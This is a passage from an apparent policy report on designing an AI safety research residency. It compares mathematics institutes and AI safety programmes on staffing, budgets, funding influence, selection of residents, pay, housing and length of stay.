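As with Peter Goddard at the Newton Institute and Princeton, though, a shared person doesn't establish that one institution copied the other. RESI explains its approach through the history of cryptography, with early aviation as a second example, and credits no institute in that explanation, so its likeness to the Simons Institute counts only as resemblance. Be Giant comes closer to naming a source for MAISI, reporting that MAISI will borrow approaches typical of a university mathematics department. But departments and visitor institutes both run seminars and working groups, so this is little evidence of borrowing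 from Princeton. The comparison is also in the reporter's words, not Tsimerman's.

### A shared research office

Constellation in Berkeley is mainly a place to work. Visitors there work alongside people who know the field, and several AI companies are a short journey away.

This kind of host is the easiest to set up because it needs no theme, professors or agreement about which research matters most. Wallsten's budget for a governance institute includes $800,000 a year for about 10,000 square feet of premises for some twenty-five people. That is $32,000 each, so a desk for three months would cost roughly $8,000. Wallsten assumed a site away from any large city, and an office in Berkeley would cost more. Even so, if visitors keep their salaries from elsewhere, a shared office could host them for a small fraction of what an institute spends.

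A shared office cannot easily supply standing with universities. A safety researcher will know of Constellation, but the head of a mathematics department may well not, and could be reluctant to grant leave for a stay there. Visas are also likely to be harder to get than at a university. A shared office therefore suits people already in the field better than the established mathematicians whom MAISI wants to attract.

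### What permanent staff do for visitors

The Institute for Advanced Study has about ten visitors for each professor, and visitors often apply because of the Faculty. Tenure helps the Faculty choose and mentor them well. A professor who expects to stay for twenty years can follow a visitor's work, invite them back and write references that appointment committees trust. Because their own job is secure, the professor can also pick someone whose research a donor or director dislikes.

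The drawback is that tenured appointments are very hard to undo. If interest in a subject declines, its professor stays and will probably keep choosing visitors who work on it. The Santa Fe Institute avoids this problem by having no tenured posts, and its returning external faculty provide much of the continuity.

Many of Santa Fe's external faculty can keep a loose tie to the institute because they have secure university posts. AI safety has few such posts. An institute that copied the network today would draw many of its affiliates from companies and from non-profits funded by short grants. These affiliates would have less security, and company staff would also have less freedom to discuss their work.

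The Newton Institute has no resident professors. It relies on each programme's organisers and a permanent office that handles everything else. The organisers leave when the programme ends, so unless someone on the staff knows the field, nobody will notice when a new visitor repeats work that failed two years earlier.

For AI safety, a few senior researchers on renewable terms of three to five years look like the best compromise. Tenure would commit a new institute to today's view of a field that changes every year. It is also expensive, since a permanent post costing $250,000 a year needs an endowment of $5 million at a yearly draw of 5%. Wallsten suggests something similar for the first five scholars, who would commit their main effort for at least three years and come from at least three disciplines. Wallsten would choose them for the quality of their current work, not their fame. This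 is sensible, but harder for an institute that also needs a reputation to attract visitors.

### What a new institute costs

Wallsten's proposal is also the clearest documented case in AI policy research of copying existing institutes, although the institute it proposes does not exist yet. Wallsten describes the planned institute as close in spirit to the Institute for Advanced Study and calls the Santa Fe Institute a structural precedent. The proposal follows Santa Fe in having no programme directors, appointing scholars individually and admitting company members who pay for access to research without directing it. The institute would study how to govern AI, not how to build it safely, so its scholars would not need access to the companies' models.

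It would have fourteen resident scholars and cost about $12 million a year. That is roughly $860,000 per scholar, far more than any of them would earn. Senior scholars would cost $200,000–300,000 each, including benefits. The itemised budget, which adds up to slightly less than $12 million, shows where the rest goes.

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Ten senior scholars and four postdocs | $3.0 million |
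| 20–30 visiting scholars | $1.5 million |
| Computing and data | $0.3 million |
| Editors, workshops and policy contacts | $1.57 million |
| Leadership, administration and board | $2.45 million |
| Premises, travel, benefits and reserve | $2.8 million |
| **Total** | **$11.62 million** |

The $860,000 is somewhat misleading because the budget also pays for the visitors, who would stay for three to six months and add between 5 and 15 scholar-years to the residents' 14. Dividing the itemised total by all of these gives about $400,000 to $610,000 per scholar-year. This range is fairer to compare with other programmes, and it is still at least one and a half times what a senior scholar costs.

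The visitor budget looks too small. It would cover 20 people at $75,000 or 30 at $50,000, the stipends Wallsten proposes, but leave nothing for the travel and housing support that visitors are also meant to receive. The institute would also have only 5 to 15 visitors alongside 14 residents on an average day, whereas the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton has about ten visitors for each permanent professor.

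At Wallsten's rates, MAISI's $10 million would cover roughly two semesters at full size. Thirty people for a semester of four and a half months come to about 11 scholar-years, which would cost $4.5–7 million. The money could go further if universities keep paying part of their professors' salaries, or less far because of Bay Area prices. Either way, MAISI will need more money soon, and its funder will then have a chance to reconsider.

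Wallsten would start much smaller, with $3–5 million in the first year, three or four resident scholars and perhaps 8–10 visitors, and reach full size in the fourth or fifth year. The Santa Fe Institute also started small, with a summer workshop, before its founders tried to raise an endowment.

### Who pays and what they can influence

An endowment gives a funder the least continuing influence. Wallsten suggests that AI companies could jointly give $250 million, which would produce $12.5 million a year at 5%. Donors would have no board seats, no veto and no right to take the money back. Wallsten's precedent is the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust. It put in $130 million at first and added $150 million in 2022.

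Even an irrevocable gift lets donors shape an institute at the start, when someone picks the first trustees and writes the mission. Meta's Oversight Board has secure funding, but its work is mostly limited to individual decisions about posts. An endowment must also keep up with inflation, so drawing 5% a year forever requires investment returns well above 5%. Few institutes raise an endowment of this size. The Santa Fe Institute's founders hoped for $300 million, but Wallsten reports that the institute ran operating deficits in 2022 and 2023, on budgets of about $11.4 million and $9.2 million.

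Research councils and other public funders award grants through competitions and renewals. A mathematics institute that depends on them has to keep its subjects broad enough to satisfy reviewers from the whole discipline, but no single donor can end its funding. Public funders can also respond to new technology. Roberts describes a week-long workshop on teaching partial differential equations to a computer, which two US institutes, one of them new, ran in October 2025. AI safety is more exposed to politics than mathematics is. The US government's AI Safety Institute was renamed and lost much of its original purpose in June 2025, less than two years after its founding. A government can redirect its own office far more easily than a grant to a university, but an American residency with public money should still expect its subject to go in and out of favour.

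Public and private funders also rely on a small circle of experts. Goldwasser is one of the advisers to an international AI safety research effort that includes the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. If RESI sought money from that effort, she would need to stay out of the funding decision.

A single foundation can act much faster. One grant from the Simons Foundation started the Simons Institute, and Coefficient Giving's $10 million allowed MAISI to plan a semester within months of its director's Fields Medal. Such a foundation rarely needs to tell researchers what to conclude, because it has already chosen whom to fund. Its influence is strongest at renewal, when an institute with no other income can't afford to lose the grant. In AI safety, funding is concentrated across the whole field. Under its old name, Coefficient Giving was also a leading funder of the Future of Humanity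 Institute and the main funder of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A residency that it turned down would have few comparable funders to approach.

RESI also asks the public for small gifts. Its donation page, *Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI)*, shows the logo of the Edward Charles Foundation, which probably receives donations on RESI's behalf. Each small donor has almost no influence, but together they seldom give enough to pay for a building and its visitors.

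Money from AI companies brings the most obvious conflict of interest. The companies can offer contacts and computing power that no one else has, but safety researchers need to examine their products. Their influence can be subtle. The Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort in October to help mathematicians adapt to AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are the other backers, and that the effort will fund mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) links OpenAI's $5 million pledge to a backlash among mathematicians.

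Checking this research is useful, and a foundation between the companies and the mathematicians gives some protection. But OpenAI's repository then held 719 mathematical manuscripts, so the programme will probably review some of the donors' own work. The companies can benefit without influencing any verdict, because the programme directs mathematicians' time towards questions raised by the companies' products.

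Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) followed a meeting of 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry. It recommends lasting partnerships with industry and government, including on AI safety, and says these should be "guided by the mathematics community". A residency could do this by letting companies pay into a common fund while a committee with no company employees chooses the themes and visitors. It should also keep enough in reserve to finish a cohort's stay if a company withdraws because of the visitors' findings.

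## Selecting the residents

The Institute for Advanced Study accepts about 200 Members a year from an average of more than 1,500 applicants. The MATS training fellowship had 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 and made 126 offers, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of an unsigned working analysis of its own admissions data. Selectors at both have to predict what each applicant would achieve during a stay, mostly from a few pages of writing and some references.

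### Reserved places by career stage

Princeton's Faculty choose Members mainly on the expectation that the stay will produce "work of significance and originality". This looks at the coming year, so a famous name isn't enough by itself. But it is hard to apply to a professor with fifty papers and a new PhD with two, and the School of Mathematics avoids most such comparisons by dividing its 85 or so places into five categories. The Institute for Advanced Study gave these numbers for 2025–26:

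| Category | Places | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Postdoctoral | about 35 | People up to five years past the PhD |
| Joint postdoctoral | about 10 | Postdocs who will also hold a post at Rutgers or Princeton University |
| Von Neumann Fellowships | about 8 | Distinguished researchers 5 to 15 years past the PhD |
| Other mid-to-senior | about 12 | Anyone more than five years past the PhD, including people on sabbatical |
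| Special year | about 20 | People at any stage who want to work on the year's theme |

Just over half the places go to postdocs. Candidates for the joint posts must apply to both institutions, and both must select them.

The categories also provide mentors. The School asks von Neumann Fellows to help with postdocs and typically assigns four to six to each Fellow who takes part, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Von Neumann Fellowships*. Eight Fellows could therefore look after 32 to 48 postdocs, and the School admits about 45 a year. If it took the 85 highest-scoring applicants, it might get too few senior people to mentor the postdocs.

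With fixed categories, the Faculty may reject someone in one category who is stronger than someone they admit in another. Researchers more than five years past the PhD are also no longer eligible for the largest group of places. Counting years from the PhD would work badly in AI safety, where some good researchers don't have one.

The MATS Residency sorts applicants by what they need next. MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* describes the Bridge track as an "on-ramp" for experienced professionals from other fields. Anchor is a two-year path for staff researchers, and Incubation is for people developing a new research agenda or organisation. Like the Princeton categories, the tracks let reviewers compare people in similar positions, though this similarity doesn't show that MATS borrowed the idea. MATS doesn't seem to advertise a number of places for each track, so one popular track could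 take most of them. None of the AI safety programmes discussed here appears to reserve places.

### Invitation by organisers

The Isaac Newton Institute leaves most of the selection to each programme's outside organisers. According to its advice to visitors, it invites people for longer stays on the organisers' recommendation, as far as money and space allow, and has normally committed almost all its resources long before the programme starts.

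The organisers have read the candidates' papers, heard them lecture and perhaps worked with them, which is far better evidence than an application form. They can also balance the group's expertise, for example by inviting both people who know the experiments and people who prove theorems to a programme on living matter. And they can bring in busy senior researchers who would never enter a competition. In one annual report, the Isaac Newton Institute calls its named fellowships a "most effective and welcome tool" for attracting key participants to long stays.

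However, organisers can invite only people they have heard of. Seven organisers probably know most of the established figures in their subject, but fewer of those figures' students and fewer still of the researchers in neighbouring fields. Committing the money early makes this worse, because someone who does their first important work a year before the programme may find the places already filled.

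The Newton Institute admits other people in several ways. Each programme has money for stays of a few days to a couple of months, and the organisers usually allocate it after settling the programme's main shape. Anyone can apply to the workshops. PhD students and recent PhDs at British universities can join a Junior Membership scheme. Ramanujan Fellowships, which the institute advertised for its 2025 programmes, bring early-career researchers from low- and middle-income countries for one to three months. These routes mostly add junior researchers and short-term visitors to a core group that the organisers have already chosen.

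Senior researchers whom the organisers don't know can now apply to the Simons Institute too. *Simons-Berkeley Research Fellowships for Spring 2026* (Kannan, 2025) advertised only research fellowships. The latest call, for spring 2027, also invited applications from "long-term visitors", who must be active in the field and past their postdoctoral years. The institute hasn't announced how many places it will fill this way, and the organisers probably still invite many of the participants.

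MATS delegates in a similar way, but to choose trainees. Its staff select advisers, who select mentors, who select fellows, in what MATS calls a "chain of trust". Like the Newton Institute, it can therefore cover subjects in which its staff are not experts. The drawback is that if no adviser takes a line of research seriously, its supporters are unlikely to become mentors, which would leave applicants who want to work on it with nobody to apply to.

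### Open calls and eligibility

The Santa Fe Institute fills its postdoctoral fellowships by open competition. For 2026 it accepted applications from people in any scientific discipline who had strong quantitative skills and had received a PhD within the past six years. Applicants sent a two-page research statement, three letters of recommendation and one page on their interest in the institute. The institute suggested questions for that page, including what input from other fields would most improve the applicant's research and which parts of that research are difficult to pursue in a normal academic setting. These are good questions because a publication list shows how able an applicant is but not whether they would do better in Santa Fe than in an ordinary department.

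The institute appoints its external faculty separately. Its announcements list the new members' names and home posts, but don't invite applications or explain how it chose them. The seven who joined in 2024 included a chemist, an anthropologist and a professor of music (Santa Fe Institute, *SFI welcomes New External Faculty 2024*, 2024). An older notice gives external faculty three-year terms (Santa Fe Institute, *SFI board and faculty appointments*). If that is still the rule, an appointment can last indefinitely only if the institute keeps renewing it. A competition makes sense for postdocs, whose work the institute may never have seen, and direct appointment makes sense for professors with long records.

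Constellation's Visiting Fellowship is for people already working full-time on AI safety. It takes a new cohort each quarter, and anyone can refer a candidate by email, according to Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship*. Fellows can return, but only for up to six months in any two years. The full-time rule is easy to apply and a fairly reliable test of commitment. But it excludes established mathematicians who are curious about safety and still have a post in a department, the kind of people MAISI wants to attract.

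Iliad does almost the opposite and selects on "estimated mathematical strength". A strong mathematician who has never read a paper on alignment can therefore get in, which is reasonable because much of the programme is teaching. Iliad also gives applicants to its taught courses a decision within two weeks of the deadline, which would be difficult if it had to assess long research plans. But a resident who chooses their own problem also needs judgement about which problems matter. Without it, a talented person could easily spend six months on a beautiful question with no bearing on safety.

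Applicants to the MATS fellowship first choose one or more broad tracks, such as theory or policy. Those who get through then apply to particular "streams", each led by one or more mentors with their own research agenda. MATS compares this to applying to PhD supervisors. It requires no earlier experience in AI safety. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* gives one example of this in practice, as its writer had no machine-learning experience when applying and got into the stream run by OpenAI's safety team.

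Applicants to the MATS Residency submit one work sample, two references and a plan for the stay. MATS says they need neither a PhD nor a long publication record, and referees can vouch for confidential work. The Residency's own team reviews the applications, with outside advice where appropriate, and shortlisted applicants then have an interview or a paid work test. MATS also asks applicants what they would do without a place. This is the most direct way to find out whether the Residency would make a difference, although applicants have a reason to make their alternatives sound worse than they are.

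The main criterion is how much the work could reduce catastrophic risk from AI. This is harder to judge than Princeton's criterion, because reviewers must decide both whether the work will succeed and whether success would reduce that risk.

### How far experts agree about proposals

Much of the evidence on expert selection comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH spends more than 80% of its $30.3 billion annual budget on research grants reviewed by panels of scientists, according to Pier et al. (2017).

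In a 2018 study by Elizabeth Pier and colleagues, 43 reviewers assessed the same 25 NIH applications and showed no agreement on which were better. According to one of the researchers, each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers converted the number of weaknesses into a score in different ways (Hamilton, 2018, *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*). Two reviewers could therefore find the same three flaws and give quite different scores.

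All the proposals in the study had eventually won funding, some at once and the others after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. So the reviewers were trying to tell excellent proposals from good ones, and they might have agreed much more about bad ones. But a residency with ten applicants for each place also has to tell excellent applicants from good ones once it has rejected the weak ones.

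Discussion may not help, since earlier work by the same group found that it widened the disagreements between panels. Members of a panel tend to persuade one another, so they leave feeling that they have found the right answer, while another panel has settled on a different one. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* found that even the final scores were a poor guide to what the grants went on to produce.

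There is now comparable evidence from AI safety. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested how well AI models can judge safety research proposals, which first required measuring how well people can. They recruited ten safety researchers from MATS and Constellation, with between six months and four years of experience. Each of 135 proposals was scored from 1 to 5 by four of the researchers, who then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

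Before discussion, two researchers who had read the same pair of proposals agreed on the better one 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. After discussion, they agreed 49% of the time. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements that followed a discussion and in which the researcher reported strong confidence, and there were just 65 such comparisons. The 77% that Baig and colleagues give as expert performance on their finished test measures agreement on 92 easy pairs, selected because one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart.

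A real panel would probably do somewhat better. An AI model wrote the proposals, and after several rounds of filtering they may have been more alike than real applications are. The researchers sometimes judged work outside their own specialities, and they had 90 minutes for fifteen proposals, about six minutes each. A residency panel would also assess the applicants themselves, using references and past work, whereas these researchers saw only a plan.

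In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, 6% because both had found it confusing, and 9% because one of them didn't know about earlier work. A conversation can fix these problems, which make up about a third of the total. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations or how future AI systems would behave, and 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. More discussion won't settle these last two kinds, and a panel that reaches a consensus on them may have followed its most confident member.

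The models did worse than the people. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched the experts' choices on 60% of the selected pairs, and no other model in the study did clearly better than chance. MATS already uses language models for early screening, but they score applicants' skills and experience. The result therefore doesn't show that this screening fails, but it is a good reason not to let a model rank research plans yet.

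### Do the scores predict anything?

Agreement between judges is useful only if their scores are related to how people do later. MATS is one of the few AI safety organisations with enough data to check this, and its *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares applicants' submissions and reviewers' scores with the ratings mentors gave the same people during the programme. In three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows each, the application data accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings. The square roots of these shares give correlations of about 0.28, 0.58 and 0.51.

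These figures could be too high or too low. The analysis fitted several features to a few dozen people, which tends to make the result look stronger than it is. But it covers only people whom MATS admitted, so range restriction may lower the figures. If the selectors have already removed everyone with a low score, the remaining scores are too similar to predict much, even if the score is a good guide across the whole applicant pool.

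Range restriction may explain an odd finding about a coding test. Applicants who did well on the test were more likely to get in, but among those admitted, scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings (MATS, 2026). MATS recommends giving the test less weight. That may be right, but the data can't show how the people the test kept out would have done. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* describes the same difficulty in a student fellowship. Interview scores predicted nothing, and in some rounds the fellowship had admitted only about fifteen of the 37 or 40 people interviewed. In the spring rounds, though, it had admitted most applicants, so range restriction can't be the whole explanation.

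MATS's data are also relevant to the worry about narrow networks. In the summer 2026 round, mentors put 19.6% of the applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation on their ranked lists, compared with 7.2% of the others, according to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*. Mentors may be more willing to take a risk on an applicant whose referee they know. But applicants with referees at these organisations have often worked in the field already and may be better prepared.

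If mentors were lowering the bar for people with connections, those people should do worse than the others once admitted. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that in an earlier cohort they did slightly better, with an average rating of 7.65 against 7.31 for the rest. This is weak evidence against favouritism, since only 32 people had connections and the ratings came from mentors who may have known the same referees. Information about the referee also did not improve predictions of mentors' ratings once the analysis accounted for the reviewers' scores. A residency that wants outsiders could therefore hide the referees' affiliations during the first reading and probably lose very little.

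AI tools have made some kinds of evidence less useful. In the same summer round, some applicants took a test of research judgement in which they assessed a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that 24 people whom MATS flagged for misusing AI averaged 64 points, the same as applicants in the top grade. A polished research plan is now also weak evidence. The MATS Residency allows applicants to use AI tools if they disclose it, which is easier to enforce than a ban, but selectors then have to rely more on the work sample, the references and a live interview.

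### What a better panel is worth

Suppose that 400 people apply for 30 places and a panel gives each of them a score. Assume that the scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the panel takes the 30 highest. It is accepting the top 7.5%, so its cut-off is about 1.44 standard deviations above the mean. The average score of the people above the cut-off is the height of the curve at that point divided by the share accepted:

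0.1416 / 0.075 ≈ 1.89

The people chosen therefore average about 1.89 standard deviations above the mean on the panel's score. But the aim is to select for promise, meaning how well people would actually do. If promise rises linearly with the score, the group's expected promise is 1.89 times the correlation between the two, in standard deviations above the mean.

If the correlation is 0.3, near the bottom of the range in the MATS data, the thirty chosen applicants average 0.57 standard deviations above the mean applicant in promise, about the level of someone who beats 72% of the pool. If it is 0.6, just above the top of the range, they average 1.13 standard deviations above the mean, about the level of someone who beats 87%. Thirty applicants chosen at random would be expected to match the mean.

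The panel also misses many of the best people. If promise is normally distributed too, a panel with a correlation of 0.6 would find about ten or eleven of the thirty most promising applicants. At 0.3 it would find about five, and drawing names at random would find two. Even a good panel would therefore reject most of the thirty, so a rejection isn't strong evidence about an applicant's ability.

Adding a second kind of evidence improves selection more than advertising more widely. Doubling the pool to 800 applicants raises the average score of the chosen thirty to about 2.18, which at a correlation of 0.3 means an expected promise of 0.65, a small gain for twice the reading. If two scores each have a correlation of 0.3 with promise and none with each other, their best combination has a correlation of √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42, with promise, and the expected promise rises to 0.80 with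 the original 400 applicants.

Two nearly uncorrelated scores may both be useful for selecting residents. In the MATS data, the correlation between the test of research judgement and the main score for skills and experience was only 0.03, and each predicted the mentors' choices about equally well. MATS had no performance ratings for that cohort at the time, so it is unknown whether both scores predict good research.

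The same arithmetic can be used to compare open calls with invitation. If organisers know 60 suitable people and invite the best 30, their judgement might have a correlation of 0.6 with promise, since they know these people well. But because they choose half the group, the average score of those chosen is only 0.8, so their expected promise is 0.48. The open call with 400 applicants and a poor panel did better, at 0.57.

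This assumes that the 60 people are no better on average than the 400 applicants. If they are better by more than about a tenth of a standard deviation, invitation is the better method. A difference that large seems very likely in an established subject such as number theory, because the organisers know most of the leading people. It is much less certain in AI safety, where many of the people a residency might want still work in other fields and have never met the organisers. A safety residency therefore has more to gain from an open call than the Newton Institute does.

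### Choosing thirty people

One reasonable plan is to fill about ten of the thirty places by early invitation and the rest by an open call. The organisers could choose the invited group for the skills the theme needs, and that group would give other people a reason to apply. The organisers could divide the open places roughly by experience and reserve at least a few for established researchers from outside AI safety, who would probably lose to people already in the field if reviewers directly compared their records in AI safety.

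For the open places, two readers could spend six minutes each on every application, only to remove the clearly weak ones, which would take 80 hours for 400 applicants. Three readers could then spend half an hour each on the best hundred, which would take another 150 hours. Before they talk to one another, they should score the work sample separately from the plan and record how confident they are. Their meeting can then concentrate on misreadings and on earlier work that one of them didn't know about.

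When the readers still disagree because they have different views of how AI will develop, averaging their scores is a poor solution because it favours applicants whom everyone finds acceptable over those whom one expert thinks outstanding and another thinks misguided. The residency could instead let each reader fill one place on their own judgement, or draw lots among the borderline applicants. The first option has the advantage that somebody in the building will want the resident's project to succeed.

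## Length of stay, pay, housing and compute

Many of the best applicants for a residency already have a job, a home and perhaps a family somewhere else. Whether they can come depends on how long they would have to stay and who would pay their salary, rent and research costs. The mathematics institutes spend heavily on bringing people in and housing them. AI safety programmes have another large cost, which is compute, the processing power researchers need to run or train AI models.

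### How long people stay

| Programme | Length | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Advanced Study, School of Mathematics | 2 to 11 months; one or two years for postdocs | 2025–26 intake |
| Isaac Newton Institute programmes | 4 weeks, 4 months or 6 months | 2023–24 |
| Simons Institute, standard programmes | One semester | 2026 call |
| Santa Fe Institute postdoctoral fellowships | Up to 3 years | 2027 cohort |
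| Constellation Visiting Fellowship | 3 to 6 months | Autumn 2026 |
| MATS fellowship | 10 to 12 weeks | Summer 2026 to winter 2027 |
| MATS Residency | 6 to 24 months | Winter 2027 intake |

The table gives advertised lengths, and actual stays can be quite different. Most people at a six-month Newton programme come for about a month. MATS fellows often stay longer than advertised, because they can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month. MATS reports that more than 80% of fellows who apply get one. An extended stay lasts roughly nine to fifteen months in total, so the first twelve weeks are partly a trial.

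Mathematics institutes are also trying shorter stays. The Simons Laufer Mathematical Sciences Institute (SLMath) in Berkeley will run intensive month-long programmes in spring 2027, and visitors can come for as little as one week, according to its *Spring 2027 Call for Membership*. In Princeton, the School of Mathematics will host up to five groups of two to four collaborators for two or three weeks in summer 2027 and pay for their travel and housing (Institute for Advanced Study). These groups arrive with a joint project and can start work immediately, so they need much less time than people who have never met.

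### What decides the length

A professor who goes away for six weeks in February usually can't teach that term, so the trip uses up as much leave as a four-month stay, while six weeks in July may use up none. The natural lengths of stay for academics are therefore a summer, a term or a year. Princeton's memberships for senior mathematicians usually last a year but can be for one term, and the Simons Institute's standard programme lasts a semester.

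The School of Mathematics at the Institute for Advanced Study set a deadline of 1 December 2025 for sabbaticals in 2027–28, about 21 months before the academic year starts (*Applying for a Sabbatical in the School of Mathematics*). The early date helps professors whose departments want to know their plans sooner. People with a sabbatical in 2026–27 could still use the ordinary application.

The MATS Residency offers established academics a "supported sabbatical" of up to two years, and MATS will consider part-time arrangements. Few universities give sabbaticals that long, so a professor who wanted to stay the full two years would probably need unpaid leave for some of it.

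Family needs can favor either longer or shorter stays. A child who moves for one term changes schools twice, which makes a full year easier than four months. But a partner with a career may not be able to move for a year. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Member and Visiting Scholar FAQs* explains that whether a partner can work depends on their visa, and that the Institute doesn't create jobs for partners. MATS suggests its Residency to people who can't "uproot" their lives for a fellowship, since Residents must be in person for only a third of their stay.

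Visa rules can prevent a stay. MATS helps its fellows get J-1 visas. Iliad told an applicant from outside the UK that it couldn't offer visas. It has written letters of invitation, but warned that these don't guarantee entry. A programme that doesn't sponsor visas has to work within the rules for ordinary visitors, which limit how long people can stay and often whether anyone can pay them.

MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk* justifies the length of the Residency by arguing that the main problems in safety "take years, not weeks". The main problems in mathematics take years too, but mathematicians have managed with short visits because they can take a half-finished proof home and continue by email. A safety researcher whose experiments run on the residency's compute may have to stop when the funding ends. Experimental projects therefore need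 either a longer stay or a compute budget that continues after the stay ends.

### Housing and pay that keep people longer

Members of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton live in an apartment village that the architect Marcel Breuer designed in 1957, according to the Institute's *Campus Resources*. The walk across campus takes less than five minutes. Members' children can attend the local public schools, and the on-site nursery gives them priority and reduced fees. Under the 2019–20 rules, the Institute generally paid 25% of nursery or preschool fees for one child, but only if the Member stayed at least three consecutive months. Such rules favour long stays and cost far less than salaries.

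A new residency can't build a residential village, but it could rent a block of flats for the year and let residents bring their families. The MATS Residency instead pays up to $25,000 towards relocation, including some of the costs for a partner and dependent children. This is more flexible, but newcomers have to find their own housing in London, Berkeley or Washington and are less likely to be neighbours.

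The Simons Foundation funded fellowships at the Newton Institute that gave key participants, including a programme's organisers, more generous support for staying longer than they otherwise would. This is a sensible use of limited money, because the others have less reason to stay if the three or four people everyone wants to talk to leave after a fortnight.

Most Newton visitors get much less. The institute spent £2.85 million on travel and subsistence in 2023–24, when programme and workshop participants spent a total of 37,834 days there. That is about £75 per participant per day. The institute has warned visitors that housing in Cambridge is very expensive, and it has asked some participants to find part of the money elsewhere, according to its page *How to participate*. The page is undated but probably old, because it mentions the Inland Revenue, a tax office abolished in 2005. The Ramanujan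 Fellowships for researchers from poorer countries cover accommodation and up to £1,200 of travel, but add only £25 a day.

An institute can pay visitors £75 a day only because somebody else pays their salaries. For professors, that is usually their university, which may pay for only one term of leave. The Simons Fellows in Mathematics programme extends a research leave from one term to a full academic year, according to the Simons Foundation's *2026 Simons Fellows in Mathematics Announced* (2026). Under the foundation's *Open Call* for 2025, it paid up to half of a fellow's academic-year salary and benefits, capped at $125,000, plus up to $10,000 for expenses.

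AI safety funders could copy this quite cheaply. The MATS Residency pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year, plus benefits, and has to pay that much because Residents may have no other income. A professor on half-paid leave needs only the other half. The top MATS salary would cover extending two professors' one-term visits to full years, even if each received the maximum of $125,000 plus $10,000 for expenses. The professors would also have jobs to go back to, which should make it easier for them to try an unfamiliar subject.

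### Constellation's terms

Constellation's Visiting Fellowship pays for housing in Berkeley, travel to and from the programme, and weekday lunches and dinners, but it provides no stipend. Fellows must be at the workspace an average of at least three days a week, but they choose their own hours and no activities are compulsory. They can arrive late or leave early if they are there for most of the programme, and can take part for at most six months in any two years.

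These terms suit people whose employers will keep paying them to do the same job from Berkeley, such as staff at a think tank in London or a safety institute in another country. They don't need to take leave, and their employer gets back a better-connected researcher after a few months. A PhD student with a university stipend could also manage, if their supervisor agrees.

The lack of a stipend most obviously disadvantages independent researchers between grants. Constellation may arrange a paid residency or help them find money if they mention the problem in their application, but some will see "no stipend" and not apply. Parents may also be put off, because the published terms cover the fellow's housing and travel but list no support for a partner or children. A mathematician on sabbatical would have a salary but would not meet the requirement to be working full-time on safety already.

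The limit of six months in two years keeps places open for new people and stops the centre from becoming a permanent free office for a favoured few, which could easily happen in a city as expensive as Berkeley. But someone in the middle of a year-long project has to go elsewhere.

If a residency offers no stipend, another organisation can pay one. OpenAI's pilot Safety Fellowship, which began in September 2026 and lasts almost five months, gives outside researchers a monthly stipend, compute and a desk at Constellation, though they can also work remotely. Fellows have OpenAI mentors and must produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset, so the programme is closer to a training fellowship than to a residency. They do not get access to OpenAI's internal systems (OpenAI, 2026).

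The attendance requirement matters as much as the money. If visitors came in three days out of five, a group of 30 would have about 18 people in the building on an average day. The MATS Residency takes up to 30 people a year and requires them to be in person for only a third of the time, at any of three offices, which lets it admit people who can't move. If there were 30 Residents at once and each did the minimum, about ten would be in on an average day, or three or four per office. MATS fellows and staff would be there as well, but a Resident could still go for weeks without meeting most of the others.

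### From six weeks to four months

Iliad has already tried a residency of only six weeks and replaced it. Iliad ran it with PIBBSS (now Principles of Intelligence) from 5 January to 13 February 2026 at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared research office. PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026* was aimed mainly at PhD and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science. Each resident would work with a mentor on one of 35 suggested directions or a new one, and finish with a research proposal. Iliad would then help them apply to outside funders for another 6 to 24 months of support. The stipend was $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority.

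This plan was reasonable, since six weeks is long enough to write a good proposal and the organisers could leave the full project for somebody else to fund. But a newcomer had to learn the field and choose a problem at the same time, and would then probably have to wait months for a funder's decision. The dates also ran into the start of the spring term, which was awkward for anyone with teaching.

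Applications for the first of the two replacement programmes closed on 9 March, less than four weeks after the residency ended. Iliad could hardly have known by then how many of the proposals would win funding. It described the change as an evolution of the pilot, with teaching and research in separate programmes. The Iliad Intensive is a month-long taught introduction to technical alignment. People who do well in it have a route into the Iliad Fellowship, which offers three months of research with a mentor. Iliad said it chose three months to give fellows adequate time to produce substantial research. This implies that the residency's six weeks were too short for that, though they may have been enough to plan research.

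By the autumn, Iliad had also changed its pay, giving fellows a travel-and-housing allowance of $6,000 a month and participants in the Intensive $5,000 in total. The pilot's stipend had been worth between about $4,300 and $10,900 a month, so the new flat rate is better for junior people and much worse for senior ones. The flat rate and the mentors make the fellowship more clearly a programme for people entering the field. An established mathematician who wants to spend a term trying out safety research would now do better at MAISI or in the MATS Residency.

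The change suggests that a residency for newcomers should set aside a separate period for learning the field. A month of teaching before a three-month stay would make the residency a third longer. The teaching could also take place remotely, or in the summer before a term's leave, which would suit professors better.

### What compute does to a budget

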